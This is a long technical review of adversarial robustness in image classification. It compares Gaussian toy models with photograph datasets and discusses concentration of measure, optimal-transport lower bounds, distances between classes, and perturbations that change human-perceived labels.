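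The experiments in 100 dimensions are stronger evidence. Every coordinate had mean 1 and σ = 1, and Hayes trained on 100,000 points for 200 epochs (passes through the data). With budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4, test accuracy reached 100% after about ten epochs for the linear loss, the cross-entropy loss and the hinge loss (used in support vector machines). With a budget of 10, average accuracy was between 80% and 90% for the linear and cross-entropy losses. For the hinge loss, accuracy swung between extremes, from 0% around epoch 80 to 100% around epoch 175.

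More coordinates help because a classifier can be accurate even when many of its weights have the wrong sign. At ε = 10, the formula gives each weight a 55% chance of being positive. A classifier with 55 weights of +1 and 45 of −1 has w·μ = 10 and ‖w‖₂ = 10, so it is right Φ(1), or 84%, of the time. A small majority of correct signs is enough because the signal in this experiment is very strong, with a μ of length 10.

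### What the training objective asks for

Adversarial training should produce zero weights here, not positive ones. In one dimension, the average loss under attack is −μθ + ε|θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0 whenever ε exceeds μ, so the best classifier ignores the input. Dobriban and colleagues likewise found that coordinates with means below ε should get no weight when the goal is to minimise the robust error. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for linear classifiers with three or more classes, showing that setting all weights to zero minimises the loss once the budget is large enough.

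The weight in Hayes's classifier never settles at zero, because the slope of the loss jumps there and every step overshoots. The average weight is about the size of a single step. A smaller step makes the swings smaller but doesn't change how often the weight is positive.

So the classifier fails at the task it was trained for. At ε = 1.5, a positive weight in one dimension has a robust error of Φ(0.5), or 69%, while a constant classifier has 50%. Hayes makes a claim only about the classifier's ordinary accuracy, not its robustness. But the example then shows that gradient descent on a hopeless objective can produce an accurate classifier by accident, which is a fact more about the linear loss and the update rule than about Gaussian data.

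### Are all positive weights equally good?

Hayes argues from positive weights to near-best accuracy using the proposition that any classifier whose weights are all positive achieves the lowest possible error. This is true in one dimension, because only the sign of the weight matters. In more dimensions, the proof treats the condition μ·x > 0 as if it meant x > 0, but x is a vector whose coordinates can have different signs.

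Two coordinates are enough to show the problem. If both have mean 1 and σ = 1, equal weights give the lowest possible error, Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. Weights of 1 and 0.01 are also positive, but the second coordinate then has almost no effect, and the error is 15.6%.

Hayes also argues that the error goes to zero as the number of coordinates grows, if all of them have the same mean. This is true when the weights are of similar size. If each weight is half the one before it, the error stays at about 4.2% however many coordinates there are, while the best possible error goes to zero. In general, the best weights are proportional to μ, and it is not enough for the weights to be positive. The mistake has little effect on the experiments, where all the means were equal and Hayes measured accuracy directly. It matters for extending the result to data whose coordinates differ in how informative they are,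 as pixels do.

### The comparison with photographs

Hayes trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack. The attack budgets were 32/255, 127/255 and 255/255 of the pixel range. At the two larger budgets, accuracy on unaltered test images never rose above 10%, the level of random guessing.

Between the two experiments, Hayes changed the data from Gaussian points to photographs, the model from a linear rule to a deep network, and the limit on perturbation size from a multiple of μ to a fraction of the pixel range. The number of classes and the attack also differed. Any of these differences could explain the different outcomes.

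Scale is a serious problem. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that, with pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than chance under attack. A budget of 127/255 falls short of this by a single grey level. The network that stays at 10% is therefore doing about as well as anything could on its objective. The linear classifier has an equally hopeless objective but misses the best solution.

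It is also unclear which Gaussian experiment to compare with the photographs. If the average images of two classes differ by 0.1 in some pixel, the equivalent of μ is 0.05, and a budget of 127/255 is about ten times as large. At that ratio, the Gaussian runs with the hinge loss were already unstable.

The choice of model matters as well. Liu and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 during its first 2,000 training steps. With large budgets, the gradients were small and the network stayed near its starting weights. They also found that in narrow networks, a whole layer of ReLU neurons can end up outputting zero for every training image. No gradient then passes through that layer, so the network is stuck as a constant classifier. Hayes's linear model cannot get stuck this way because the slope of the linear loss does not vanish near zero. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective*, Tanay and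 Griffin (2016) warned that when linear classifiers have adversarial examples, they differ from those that affect deep networks.

Shaeiri and colleagues show how much the results of adversarial training depend on the starting weights. Training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 failed at large budgets when the starting weights were random. A network that was already robust to 8/255, trained for five more epochs at 32/255, reached 33% accuracy on unaltered images and 16% under attack at 32/255. Both accuracies are low but above chance, and the photographs and architecture were the same as in the failed runs.

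Something like Hayes's effect also occurs on real images. A network for handwritten digits, trained from robust weights at a budget of 0.5, appeared to classify 80% of attacked images correctly, although an ideal attacker could have erased every digit. Stronger attacks reduced this to between 14% and 20%. The attack used in training had been too weak to find the erasing perturbations, so the network learned from digits that were still partly visible. The cause is different from Hayes's, but this example shows that even with non-Gaussian data, training at a budget too large for any classifier to withstand can produce something other than a constant classifier.

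### The missing control

The derivation of the update rule does not assume a Gaussian distribution. The average movement of a weight depends on the data only through the mean of yx. Similarly, Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for the linear loss and a weight vector of limited length, the most robust weights on a training set depend only on the average of yx in that set, whatever the distribution.

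A test of whether the Gaussian assumption is responsible should change only the data. An experimenter would fit a Gaussian to each CIFAR-10 class, with the same mean and covariance as the photographs, and train the same ResNet-18 on samples from these Gaussians, keeping the loss, the attack, the budget and the treatment of values outside the pixel range the same. If the network also stayed at 10% on the Gaussian samples, the shape of the data could not be the cause. If it learned from them, Hayes's case against Gaussian data would be much stronger.

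The reverse test is to train Hayes's linear classifier on photographs from two classes. The experimenter would first have to subtract the average image, because a classifier trained with the linear loss cannot learn an intercept when the classes are equally common, as Hayes shows in an appendix. Under the update rule, each weight should still tend toward the correct sign, by an amount that depends on μ/ε for that pixel. The classifier's accuracy is harder to predict because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

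### Three kinds of inference

Hayes concludes only that insights from simple data do not always transfer, and one failure is enough to establish that. This leaves open which insights do transfer. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2022), a philosophy of science article, argues that a highly simplified model cannot teach us anything about a real target unless we add information about that target. Defenders of Gaussian data can accept this, because how much information they need to add depends on the kind of conclusion they want to draw.

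A counterexample to a universal claim does not need to resemble photographs. One popular explanation of adversarial examples is that deep networks are "too linear", which suggests that linear classifiers in many dimensions must be fragile. Tanay and Griffin object that some are not, and the Gaussian model provides an example. Suppose only one of 100 coordinates carries information, with mean 3 and σ = 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 raises the best linear classifier's error from 0.13% to just 0.19%. If the same signal were spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, the error would rise to 2.3%. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile, although the example doesn't show how information is spread in photographs.

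Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning on their Gaussian model can require many more examples than ordinary learning. This lower bound carries over to any problem that includes the Gaussian one, so any guarantee that a training method needs no extra examples, whatever the distribution, is false. The bound does not by itself apply to a method meant only for photographs. To extend it to that case, one would have to show that a learner that could solve the photograph problem could also solve the Gaussian one.

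Shaeiri and colleagues prove that finding the most robust classifier for an arbitrary known distribution is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. For two equally common Gaussian classes with equal spread and an ℓ2 attacker, a one-line formula gives the most robust classifier. A general problem is at least as hard as any of its special cases, but some of those cases can be easy, so we can't infer from the Gaussian case how hard the problem is for photographs.

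Predicting an error rate or a threshold for photographs is the most demanding inference, because the Gaussian data must match the photographs in every property that determines the number. Statisticians study when a learning method performs the same on real data as on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances, a property called Gaussian universality. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) proves that this holds in high dimensions for a range of methods related to linear classifiers, and presents the result as justifying earlier theory based on Gaussian mixtures. However, *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that most known universality theorems assume an idealised setting that does not seem to fit the covariances of images from diffusion models (a common type of image generator).

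Whether Gaussian data can replace a given set of images can depend on the loss used to train the classifier. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) tests this on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. A classifier trained with the squared loss learned only from each class's mean and covariance, so Gaussian data with the same means and covariances could replace the pictures in training. With other losses, the classifier also depended on non-Gaussian features of the pictures, and the substitute failed. These results are for training without an attacker, so predictions of robust error need to be checked separately.

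Kumano proved that adversarial training is optimal on Gaussian mixtures, then tested the theory on photographs from CIFAR-100, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. The experiments kept the attack as close as possible to the one in the theorem. The model saw several labelled examples and had to classify a new one, and the attacker could change only the new one. The model also received summary coordinates instead of pixels, which made the inputs more like those in the theory. Accuracy under attack rose on Tiny ImageNet, as the theory predicts, but this result does not test the size of the effect.

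## Whether image data spread out as Gaussian data do

Proofs that every imperfect classifier is fragile, such as the one for concentric spheres, rely on concentration of measure, which means that even a small set of errors lies close to almost every input. Without it, a classifier's errors could lie far from most inputs, where an attacker could rarely reach them with a small change.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, express the limit as a function h(α, ε). Of all the sets with probability at least α, take the one that is hardest to reach. Then h is the probability that an input lies in that set or within ε of it. A classifier with an error rate of α has a robust error of at least h(α, ε), provided that perturbations within the budget preserve the true label. For a Gaussian cloud with the same spread σ in every direction and an ℓ2 attacker,

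h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ).

With α = 1% and σ = 1, a budget of 3 gives 75% and a budget of 4.65 gives 99%. In 10,000 dimensions a typical point is 100 from the centre, so these budgets are small by comparison. Whether photographs have a similar limit depends on their own h, which nobody can calculate without knowing the density of photographs.

### The widest direction in handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a region far from most of the handwritten digits in MNIST. They made a flat cut across the direction in which the training images vary most, placing it so that 1% of those images lay beyond it. The region beyond the cut also held 1% of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to the region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. The spread of the digits does not force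 errors to be that close, since the region beyond the cut has a higher probability than the errors but is much farther away.

A network with adversarial training had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. Gilmer and colleagues expect the true distance to be somewhat smaller, since attacks can miss the nearest error. Even so, the result differs from that for the concentric spheres, where only a lower error rate could move the errors much farther away.

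The digits differ from the spheres because the digits' variance is very uneven across directions. A sphere has the same variance in every direction, so every flat cut that removes 1% of the points is equally far from the center. In MNIST, about 100 of the 784 principal directions account for most of the variance. Suppose the total variance is 100. If it is spread evenly over 784 directions, each has a standard deviation of 0.36, and a 1% cut is 0.83 from the average point. If a single direction has a tenth of the variance, its standard deviation is 3.2, and a 1% cut across it is 7.4 from the average point.

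The narrow directions have the opposite effect. Gilmer and colleagues made another cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The region beyond the cut had a probability of only 0.01%, but it was just 0.084 from the average image. A classifier that errs only in that region is almost perfectly accurate, yet a very small change to an image can make it err.

These results don't rule out Gaussian digits, because the assumption that fails for MNIST is equal spread in every direction. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proves that for a Gaussian with unequal spread and an ℓ2 attacker, the formula for h still holds if σ is the standard deviation in the widest direction. A stretched Gaussian therefore has a much weaker limit than a round one with the same total variance.

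### Searching for the safest mistakes

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, divides the research on concentration into proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable and attempts to estimate robustness from measured data. Mahloujifar and colleagues tried to estimate robustness this way for general image datasets. For ℓ∞ attacks, they covered the densest groups of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. A classifier with this error set errs only on unusual images. They chose the boxes on training images and measured the result on test images.

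Any set they find gives an upper estimate of h, because a better search might find a set that is harder to reach. They prove that the estimate from the best set of boxes approaches the true h as the numbers of boxes and images grow together, but their search does not always find that set.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, "Empirically Measuring Concentration" reports a set that an attacker could reach from 8.3% of images. A well-known adversarially trained network with a similar error rate had a robust error of 10.7%, so concentration could have explained most of its weakness. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the corresponding share was 29.2%, and the network's robust error was 53.0%.

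Prescott and colleagues replaced the boxes with a single flat cut. As with a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can move a point toward the cut by ε times the sum of the absolute weights that define it. A good cut is therefore perpendicular to a direction in which the images vary a lot but whose absolute weights have a small sum. To find one, they start from the principal directions, raise the weights to various powers to change the balance between variation and sum, and keep the best cut.

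They first tested both methods on a Gaussian with 784 coordinates, where they knew the answer. With α = 5% and a budget of 1, the true h is 26.0%. The flat cut gave 26.4% and the boxes gave 89.8%. The boxes also gave estimates that were much too high for photographs, as the table shows.

| Data | ℓ∞ budget | Target error rate | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Prescott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
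| Known Gaussian | 1 | 5% | 89.8% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 5% | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5% | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 5% | 10.2% | 5.6% |

On CIFAR-10, an attacker adds only about one percentage point to the error rate of this hypothetical classifier. To see how the increase can be so small, suppose another classifier errs only on the darkest 5% of photographs. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can lower a photograph's average brightness by at most 0.031. If average brightness is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.12, the attacker can cause errors on only another 3.3% of photographs.

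Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration of measure is not an important reason why existing classifiers are weak on these datasets. Their estimates support this because, apart from a small sampling error, they can only be too high. The Gaussian test does not show how close the estimates for photographs are to the true h, but a lower true h would strengthen the conclusion.

### Mistakes that no classifier would make

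These estimates are based on a classifier that correctly labels every input outside its error set, including perturbed ones. Prescott and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier may be impossible to learn. The estimates also do not use the labels, so shuffling the labels among the images would not change the result.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a two-class Gaussian mixture. Errors are safest at the far end of one cloud, where any sensible classifier would be most certain of the label. With class centres at +3 and −3 and σ = 1, the safest set with a probability of 1% starts 5.05 from the midpoint, and an ℓ2 budget of 2 puts it within reach of 24% of points. Real classifiers are more likely to err near the midpoint, where a band with the same probability is within reach of 37% of points.

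To get a more realistic estimate for CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used a dataset in which many people had labelled each test image. They scored each image's label uncertainty as 1 minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% choose "cat", the official label, and 20% choose "dog", the score is 0.5. The images that leading robust classifiers got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all images. Zhang and Evans therefore searched only among error sets with an average score of at least 0.17.

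For classifiers with an error rate of 8% and a budget of 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from about 90% to 82%. The best trained network at the time reached 66%. Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for, but their search is also incomplete, and a better one could raise the estimate. Realistic labels explain at most part of the gap, and 16 points remain. Uncertain labels are also only one influence on where a trained classifier errs.

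### Images from a generator

Another approach replaces the photographs with a distribution from which researchers can draw as many images as they like. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses two image generators that turn a list of Gaussian random numbers into an image of a chosen class. One produces MNIST digits and the other images from ten ImageNet classes.

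If a generator stretches small distances by at most a factor of L, moving its Gaussian input by ε/L changes the image by at most ε. An attacker who can change the image by up to ε in any direction can therefore reproduce the effect of any such move. The Gaussian formula then gives a lower limit on robust error, with L in place of σ. For images of tabby cats, L was about 12.4, so an ℓ2 budget of 2 corresponds to a move of only 0.16 standard deviations. For a classifier with a 15% error rate, this gives a lower limit on robust error of about 19%.

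Zhang and colleagues trained and tested networks on the generated images, so the limit applies to the same distribution the networks were tested on. On the ImageNet classes with a budget of 2, the limit allowed a robust accuracy of 81.8%, but the best network reached 49.1%. On the digits with a budget of 3, the figures were 97.2% and 58.9%. They estimated L by sampling, which can underestimate it by missing the places where the generator stretches most. A larger L would allow higher robust accuracy, so any such error makes the reported gap too small.

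Perhaps no classifier can reach the 81.8% limit. For more evidence, Zhang and colleagues restricted the attacker to images the generator could produce. The same networks were then much more robust, and on the ImageNet classes they came closer to the limit. Adversarial examples are hard to find under this restriction, and a failed search makes a network look more robust than it is. But if the result holds, many of the networks' adversarial examples lie outside the set of images the generator can produce.

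### High density and small volume

The bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for images weakens as a class's highest density U rises. For at least one class, a random image is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of a different answer with probability at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The number of pixels does not appear in this formula, but it matters indirectly because images with more pixels are farther apart and can have a much higher density.

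Shafahi and colleagues interpret a low U as a sign of complex images. They enlarged MNIST digits to 56 × 56 pixels, so that each had 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were still far easier to fool than those trained on the enlarged digits, with and without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference at least partly to the lower density of CIFAR-10 classes. The comparison shows that the number of dimensions does not fully explain the difference, but it does not isolate the effect of density, because CIFAR-10 is also a harder task and nobody measured U for either dataset.

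*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) calls data "concentrated" when most of their probability lies in a set of tiny volume. This differs from concentration of measure, which concerns how close every sizeable set is to the rest of the data. A Gaussian cloud can have both properties. In 10,000 dimensions with σ = 1, nearly all points lie within 102 of the centre, and a ball of that radius fills only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of a ball with twice the radius.

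Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a tiny volume in this sense. To be safe from an attacker, a point must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. In many dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing an outer layer 0.1 thick leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume. All the safe points must fit in what remains. Pal and colleagues infer that photographs occupy tiny volumes, since people classify them robustly. The inference is plausible, but data can easily satisfy this condition in so many dimensions, so we learn little about photographs from it.

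Concentrating each class in a tiny volume does not guarantee robustness, because two classes could occupy the same volume. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then there is a classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ. Whether photographs meet this condition depends on the distances between image classes.

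Pal and colleagues also give an example on a sphere of radius 1 that the bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not cover. One class lies within 0.1 of a point P, and its density grows without limit toward P. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. In 500 dimensions, nearly all of the second class is about a quarter turn from P. A boundary 0.8 from P along the surface protects the whole first class and more than 99.9% of the second against perturbations up to 0.6. The second class has strong concentration of measure, but this does no harm because the classifier makes almost no errors on it.

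### Thin surfaces in many dimensions

Data can also have a tiny volume because they lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Many researchers believe photographs do, since most combinations of pixel values look like noise. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) studies classes that lie exactly on separate surfaces of this kind. A boundary halfway between the surfaces is robust to any perturbation shorter than its distance from them. But a classifier can label every point on the surfaces correctly and still be wrong just off them, and the number of directions that lead off a surface grows with the number of pixels.

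Adversarial training trains a network on points in a ball around each training image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate how little of the region around a data surface these balls can cover. Suppose the training points form a regular grid on a flat ten-dimensional surface in 784 dimensions, just close enough together that balls of a given radius cover the surface. By their formula, the same balls cover at most about 3 billionths of the region within that radius of the surface.

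A classifier that uses the label of the nearest training point does better, because each training point also sets the label of points far off the surface. For two parallel flat surfaces with k dimensions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that this classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times fewer examples than a learner that is reliable only inside the balls, or about 1,000 times fewer when k = 20. The comparison assumes that the second learner is wrong everywhere outside the balls. Real networks extrapolate, and adversarial training makes them more robust, so the theorem does not predict how badly they will do.

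Pal and colleagues built a classifier that uses such structure directly. It reconstructs an input from a few training images and takes a vote among their labels. On MNIST, it provably withstood some perturbations large enough to fool a classifier protected by randomised smoothing, a standard defence that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Their classifier assumes that the training images lie on flat surfaces, and they acknowledge that real datasets might not.

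Low-dimensional structure therefore makes a robust classifier easier to construct, but ordinary training then provides little information about most of the space around the data. This fits the generator experiments, in which networks were much more robust to attacks limited to images the generator could produce.

### The estimate that would decide the matter

For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the flat cuts show that an error rate of 5% does not by itself force the robust error above about 6.3%. This estimate dates from 2021, but newer networks do not affect it because it depends only on the images.

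It remains unclear how low the robust error of a trainable classifier can be. A decisive estimate would be a lower limit that holds for every learning method with the same training images. If that limit were close to 34%, the robust error of the best network in Zhang and Evans's comparison, the data would be mainly responsible for that network's weakness. Training a network with a robust error near 10% would show that the data are not mainly responsible. The spread of the images alone cannot establish a limit as high as 34%, because it allows a robust error of 6.3%. A limit that high would also have to account for the labels, either through the distance between the classes or through how much a learner can infer from a limited number of examples.

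## Whether image classes are separated and keep their labels under perturbation

Researchers who measure robustness on photographs usually assume that images, like the points of a truncated Gaussian mixture, have a gap between classes and keep their labels under small perturbations. They can partly check the gap by measuring distances between labelled images, but to check the labels they have to ask people to label the perturbed images.

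### Distances between images of different classes

If two images from different classes are less than twice the budget apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and any classifier must get one of them wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such conflicts in four image collections. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The last column of the table is half the smallest distance between training images of different classes, which is the largest budget that causes no conflict among them.

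| Dataset | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from test to training images | Largest budget without a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

All four collections pass, and MNIST would also pass at 0.3, another common perturbation limit. The SVHN result excludes three of the 73,257 training images, because one image appears twice with different labels and another is extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

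Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists for data with such gaps. Their classifier gives every input the class of the nearest image. Suppose images of different classes are always more than 2r apart, and an attacker moves a cat image by at most r. The altered image is still within r of a cat and more than r from every image of another class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and is not inherent in these datasets.

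### What a separated sample leaves open

The theorem requires a gap between classes across all the images that the distribution can produce, while the measurements cover only the images in the collection. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs from different classes must at least be rare, since none turned up between the test and training sets.

This reasoning can fail badly in high dimensions, as the Gaussian model shows. Take the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, each with mean 0.03 and σ = 1, and draw 5,000 points from each class. Every pair of points from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, so a classifier can label this sample perfectly even under an ℓ∞ budget of 2. New test points would be just as far away. Yet with a budget of only 0.03, every classifier has a robust error of at least 50% on the distribution.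 The distances are large only because independent noise in 10,000 coordinates keeps all points apart, including those of the same class.

Distances between classes are therefore hard to interpret without distances within classes. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls data "misaligned" when an image is closer to an image from another class than to any other image in its own, which can happen even when the classes are far apart. Suppose a test photograph of a cat is 0.30 from the nearest training cat and 0.25 from the nearest training dog. These distances are consistent with the CIFAR-10 distances in the table, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would label the photograph "dog" even without an attack. The classifier in the proof avoids this error because it is built from the whole of each class, including the test photograph.

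Yang and colleagues built networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, so networks can represent such a labelling, but the study leaves open how to learn it from the training images alone. The three training methods that gave the most robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without an attack. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of them. *It Is All About Data* describes a more favourable theoretical result, in which a learner can find a robust linear classifier for well-separated data without a large sample. That result requires a flat boundary far from both classes, and distances between pairs of images can't establish that one exists.

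### Counting the errors that conflicts force

The smallest distance shows whether any two images conflict, but not how many errors the conflicts cause. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest robust error that any classifier can have on a given set of images. They connect two images from different classes if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, then find the largest number of connected pairs that share no image. Each pair forces one error. With k images in each class and M such pairs, the lowest possible robust error is

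M / (2k).

For example, 400 conflicting pairs among 2,000 images of each class force an error of at least 10%. The pairs must not overlap because one odd-looking 3 may conflict with a hundred 7s, and a classifier can resolve all those conflicts by getting that 3 wrong. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches the bound. The name "optimal transport" comes from the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while keeping a total as small as possible. Here, moving an image onto one from the other class adds 0 to the total if the two conflict and 1 if they don't.

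They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the bound for MNIST (3s and 7s) and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5, which is enough to turn every image grey. For two CIFAR-10 classes, it rose above zero only at budgets beyond 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255. The bound therefore explains none of the errors that networks make at the budgets researchers normally use.

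The ℓ2 bounds were more informative. Adversarially trained networks had higher robust errors than the bound required, and the difference grew with the perturbation budget. Training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The comparison used the same images for the bound and the networks, so a network could in principle have memorised a robust labelling of them, and a shortage of data cannot explain the difference.

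The loss function explains part of this gap, because networks usually minimise cross-entropy rather than the error rate. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, computed the lowest possible cross-entropy under attack and found that networks did not reach this minimum but came much closer to it than to the minimum error rate.

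With more than two classes, the best possible accuracy depends on conflicts among larger groups of images as well as pairs. Suppose an attacker can turn any two of three equally common images, each from a different class, into the same picture. A classifier can be right half the time if the attacker can't make all three the same, but only a third of the time if the attacker can. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) include these larger groups and find that trained networks fall much further short of the optimum than with two classes. Checking every group is very slow, but ignoring the largest ones barely changes the result at the perturbation budgets used in practice. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) use a similar shortcut for MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing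 Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*.

All these bounds apply to a sample, and on average they are lower than the true limit for the distribution it came from. The best classifier for the distribution has the same average error on a sample, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well there. A positive bound is therefore evidence of a real limit, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence that there is none. For the 10,000 Gaussian points above, the bound at a budget of 0.03 would be zero, although the true limit is 50%. The zero bounds that Yang and colleagues cite for images add little support for their conclusion, because these bounds depend on the same kind of distances between sampled images as their other evidence.

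*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) extends the analysis beyond the sampled images by replacing each one with a Gaussian distribution centred on it. These distributions overlap, so the lowest possible error is above zero at every perturbation budget. The size of that error depends on the width of the Gaussians, which the researchers choose rather than derive from the images.

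### Perturbations that change what people see

Robust error uses the original label, so the answer "5" counts as an error even if a perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5. A classifier can therefore lower its robust error by ignoring a change that people see.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such changes in MNIST. For each test digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, picked the closest match, and changed the test digit toward it within the budget. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

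| ℓ∞ budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit met this standard. If 88% of digits can become another digit at a budget of 0.4, a classifier that always agrees with people has a robust accuracy of at most 12%. This estimate is rough because it comes from 50 digits, but published scores are far above 12%. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy at this budget. On the program's 100 altered digits, the network gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The guarantee is correct, but much of what it guarantees is that the network will keep the original label even when the digit has become a different one.

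Networks that were more robust in the usual sense did worse on this test. Among the altered digits that changed people's answers at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33%, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were more likely to miss real changes than an undefended one.

These results are consistent with the measured distances. The smallest distance between an MNIST test digit and a training digit of another class is 0.812, so no such pair conflicts at a budget of 0.4. Perturbations within that budget can still make people see most digits as a different digit, but the dataset does not contain the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them, because its digits are all centred, straightened and nearly black and white. In a truncated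 mixture, the width of the gap between classes also determines how large a perturbation the labels can withstand, but in an image collection the boundary that people would draw can pass close to the images even when the gap is wide.

Tramèr and colleagues describe an artificial distribution in which a classifier becomes too robust, meaning that it keeps its prediction even when a perturbation changes the true label. One coordinate is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. A second is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in, say, 95% of the collected data, but is almost unrelated to the label elsewhere. The rest are weak Gaussian signals. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate keeps its 95% accuracy under any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1. But changing the first coordinate by slightly more than 0.5 can reverse its sign, and therefore the true label, while the classifier's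 prediction stays the same. MNIST has features like the second coordinate. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, but would presumably be of little use for identifying digits in general.

It is less clear how much this matters for photographs at normal budgets. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that perturbations of 25/255 can reliably mislead people and that perturbations of 32/255, four times the usual budget of 8/255, can blend one class into another. Some apparent failures of the network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 32/255 may therefore be cases where the perturbation changed the image's true label.

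No single limit on perturbation size can separate harmless changes from meaningful ones, because the effect depends on what changes. In one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 perturbation of length 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random perturbation of the same length is imperceptible. A better measure of distance would have to put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification, since anyone who had it could classify an image by its nearest labelled example.

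### Separating the two kinds of change in Gaussian models

In the Gaussian model, Shi and Ding limit the attacker's movement along μ to δ and total movement to ε. Let θ be the angle between μ and the classifier's weights. The furthest that an attacker can then push a point toward the classifier's boundary is

g = β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ,

where β is the smaller of δ and ε cos θ. The first term comes from movement along μ and the second from movement perpendicular to it. For a classifier without an offset, the error under this attack is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ cos θ − g)/σ).

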